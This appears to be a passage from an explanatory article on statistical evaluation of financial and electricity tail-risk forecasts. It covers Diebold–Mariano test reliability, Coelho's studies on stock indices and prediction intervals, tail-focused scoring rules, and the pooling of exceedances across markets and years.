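Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, found in simulations that the Diebold–Mariano test has little power against models that underestimate risk at the most extreme levels, and that its statistic is heavily skewed in samples of up to two years. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, describe a comparison of financial risk forecasts in which the score differences had such heavy tails that their variance appeared to be infinite. In simulations with skewed differences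 of this kind, the test rejected too often even with 5,000 or more observations. For series with extreme spikes, a large number of exceedances may therefore not be enough to make the test reliable.

### Seven stock indices

Coelho then tested the effect on real data, using daily returns on seven stock indices from January 2000 to September 2026, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225. Six standard models forecast value-at-risk and expected shortfall for each day. Value-at-risk at the 97.5% level is the loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. A model is less conservative if it forecasts a smaller expected shortfall.

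Coelho compared the models in pairs over separate 250-day windows, which gave 2,130 tests at each level. Whenever a Diebold–Mariano test was significant, Coelho checked whether the same model was also ahead on all the other days of the evaluation period.

| | 97.5% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Median exceedances per window | 9 | 4 |
| Significant results that favoured the less conservative model | 73.1% | 80.2% |
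| Contradicted by the other days, if they favoured the less conservative model | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Contradicted by the other days, if they favoured the more conservative model | 6.9% | 10.5% |

The median is nine rather than six because a day counts if the loss exceeds either model's value-at-risk, and because some models understated the risk. At the 97.5% level, a significant result was more than twice as likely to be contradicted if it favoured the less conservative model (18.4% against 6.9%). The windows overlap in time across indices, so they are not independent. Allowing for this, Coelho estimates that the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. At the 99% level the range starts at zero, so the evidence there is borderline.

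With bootstrap critical values instead of normal ones, only 51% of the significant results at the 97.5% level favoured the less conservative model, and the rates of contradiction were much closer, at 12.9% and 9.5%.

Tests of expected shortfall forecasts are also asymmetric. With enough data, they can show that the less conservative model was worse on the days when it forecast less risk, but they can't show that it was better without an assumption about how large losses can get. A single enormous loss that hasn't happened yet could reverse the ranking. Coelho's assumption-free method was never conclusive in the 250-day windows. Over the full period, it showed that the less conservative model was worse for 48% of pairs at the 97.5% level.

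A second study compared six methods of making prediction intervals on seven data sets, including hourly German–Luxembourg day-ahead prices. Coelho ran the Diebold–Mariano test on the first half of each period and checked whether the winner also won on the second half. It did in all 72 significant comparisons of 80% intervals, but in only 90% of the 49 comparisons of 99% intervals. Winners identified with the confidence sequence were never contradicted, but it identified a winner for only 15 pairs at the 99% level.

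### Tails beyond the data

Two forecasts can differ greatly in their tails and still have nearly the same expected score under any proper score. Suppose a forecaster mixes the true distribution with a much heavier-tailed one, which gets weight ε. The expected CRPS rises by ε² times a constant. If the constant is €1,000 and ε is one in ten thousand, the increase is €0.00001, which no realistic test would detect. Yet the true distribution and the mixture give very different probabilities to a price of €50,000. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a general proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score as close as you like.

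In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) take the largest outcomes in a sample, divide each by the next largest value below the group, and compare these ratios with the ones that each forecast's tail implies. As the sample grows, the group moves further into the tail, so the comparison depends increasingly on how quickly the tail falls away. They used the method to rank five models of car-insurance injury claims. The theory assumes independent draws from one unchanging heavy-tailed distribution, which is more realistic for insurance claims than for electricity prices that change with the season. Their simulations suggest, however, that moderate changes of scale do little harm.

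### Counting and pooling

An evaluator should report the number of exceedances with every tail score. With fewer than about 25, a Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values is unreliable, and a bootstrap is better. At the 97.5% level, an evaluator needs 1,000 independent cases, or four years of 250 trading days, to expect 25 exceedances. For hourly prices, the evaluator should also count the separate days or episodes, because ten exceedances in one cold evening are not independent and amount to closer to one event than ten.

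Evaluators can collect exceedances faster by pooling data from several places. Loveday and Hertneky compared an AI weather model with a high-resolution physics-based one on 973 forecast runs over 32 months, using rain gauges across the contiguous United States. They set each station's threshold at its own 99th or 99.9th percentile of six-hour rainfall, estimated from 1990 to 2020 data. With a single threshold for the whole country, the wettest places would have dominated the result, a problem Hamill and Juras described for pooled skill scores. An evaluator of price forecasts could similarly use each market's own 99% quantile from earlier years.

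Five neighbouring markets with 250 daily cases each would have about 31 exceedances a year at the 97.5% level. But a gas shortage can push up prices in all five in the same week, so pooling them adds less evidence than 31 independent exceedances would. Pooling years avoids most of that overlap and is easy if the evaluator can rerun the model on past data. It is justified only if the older years still resemble the conditions the model will face.
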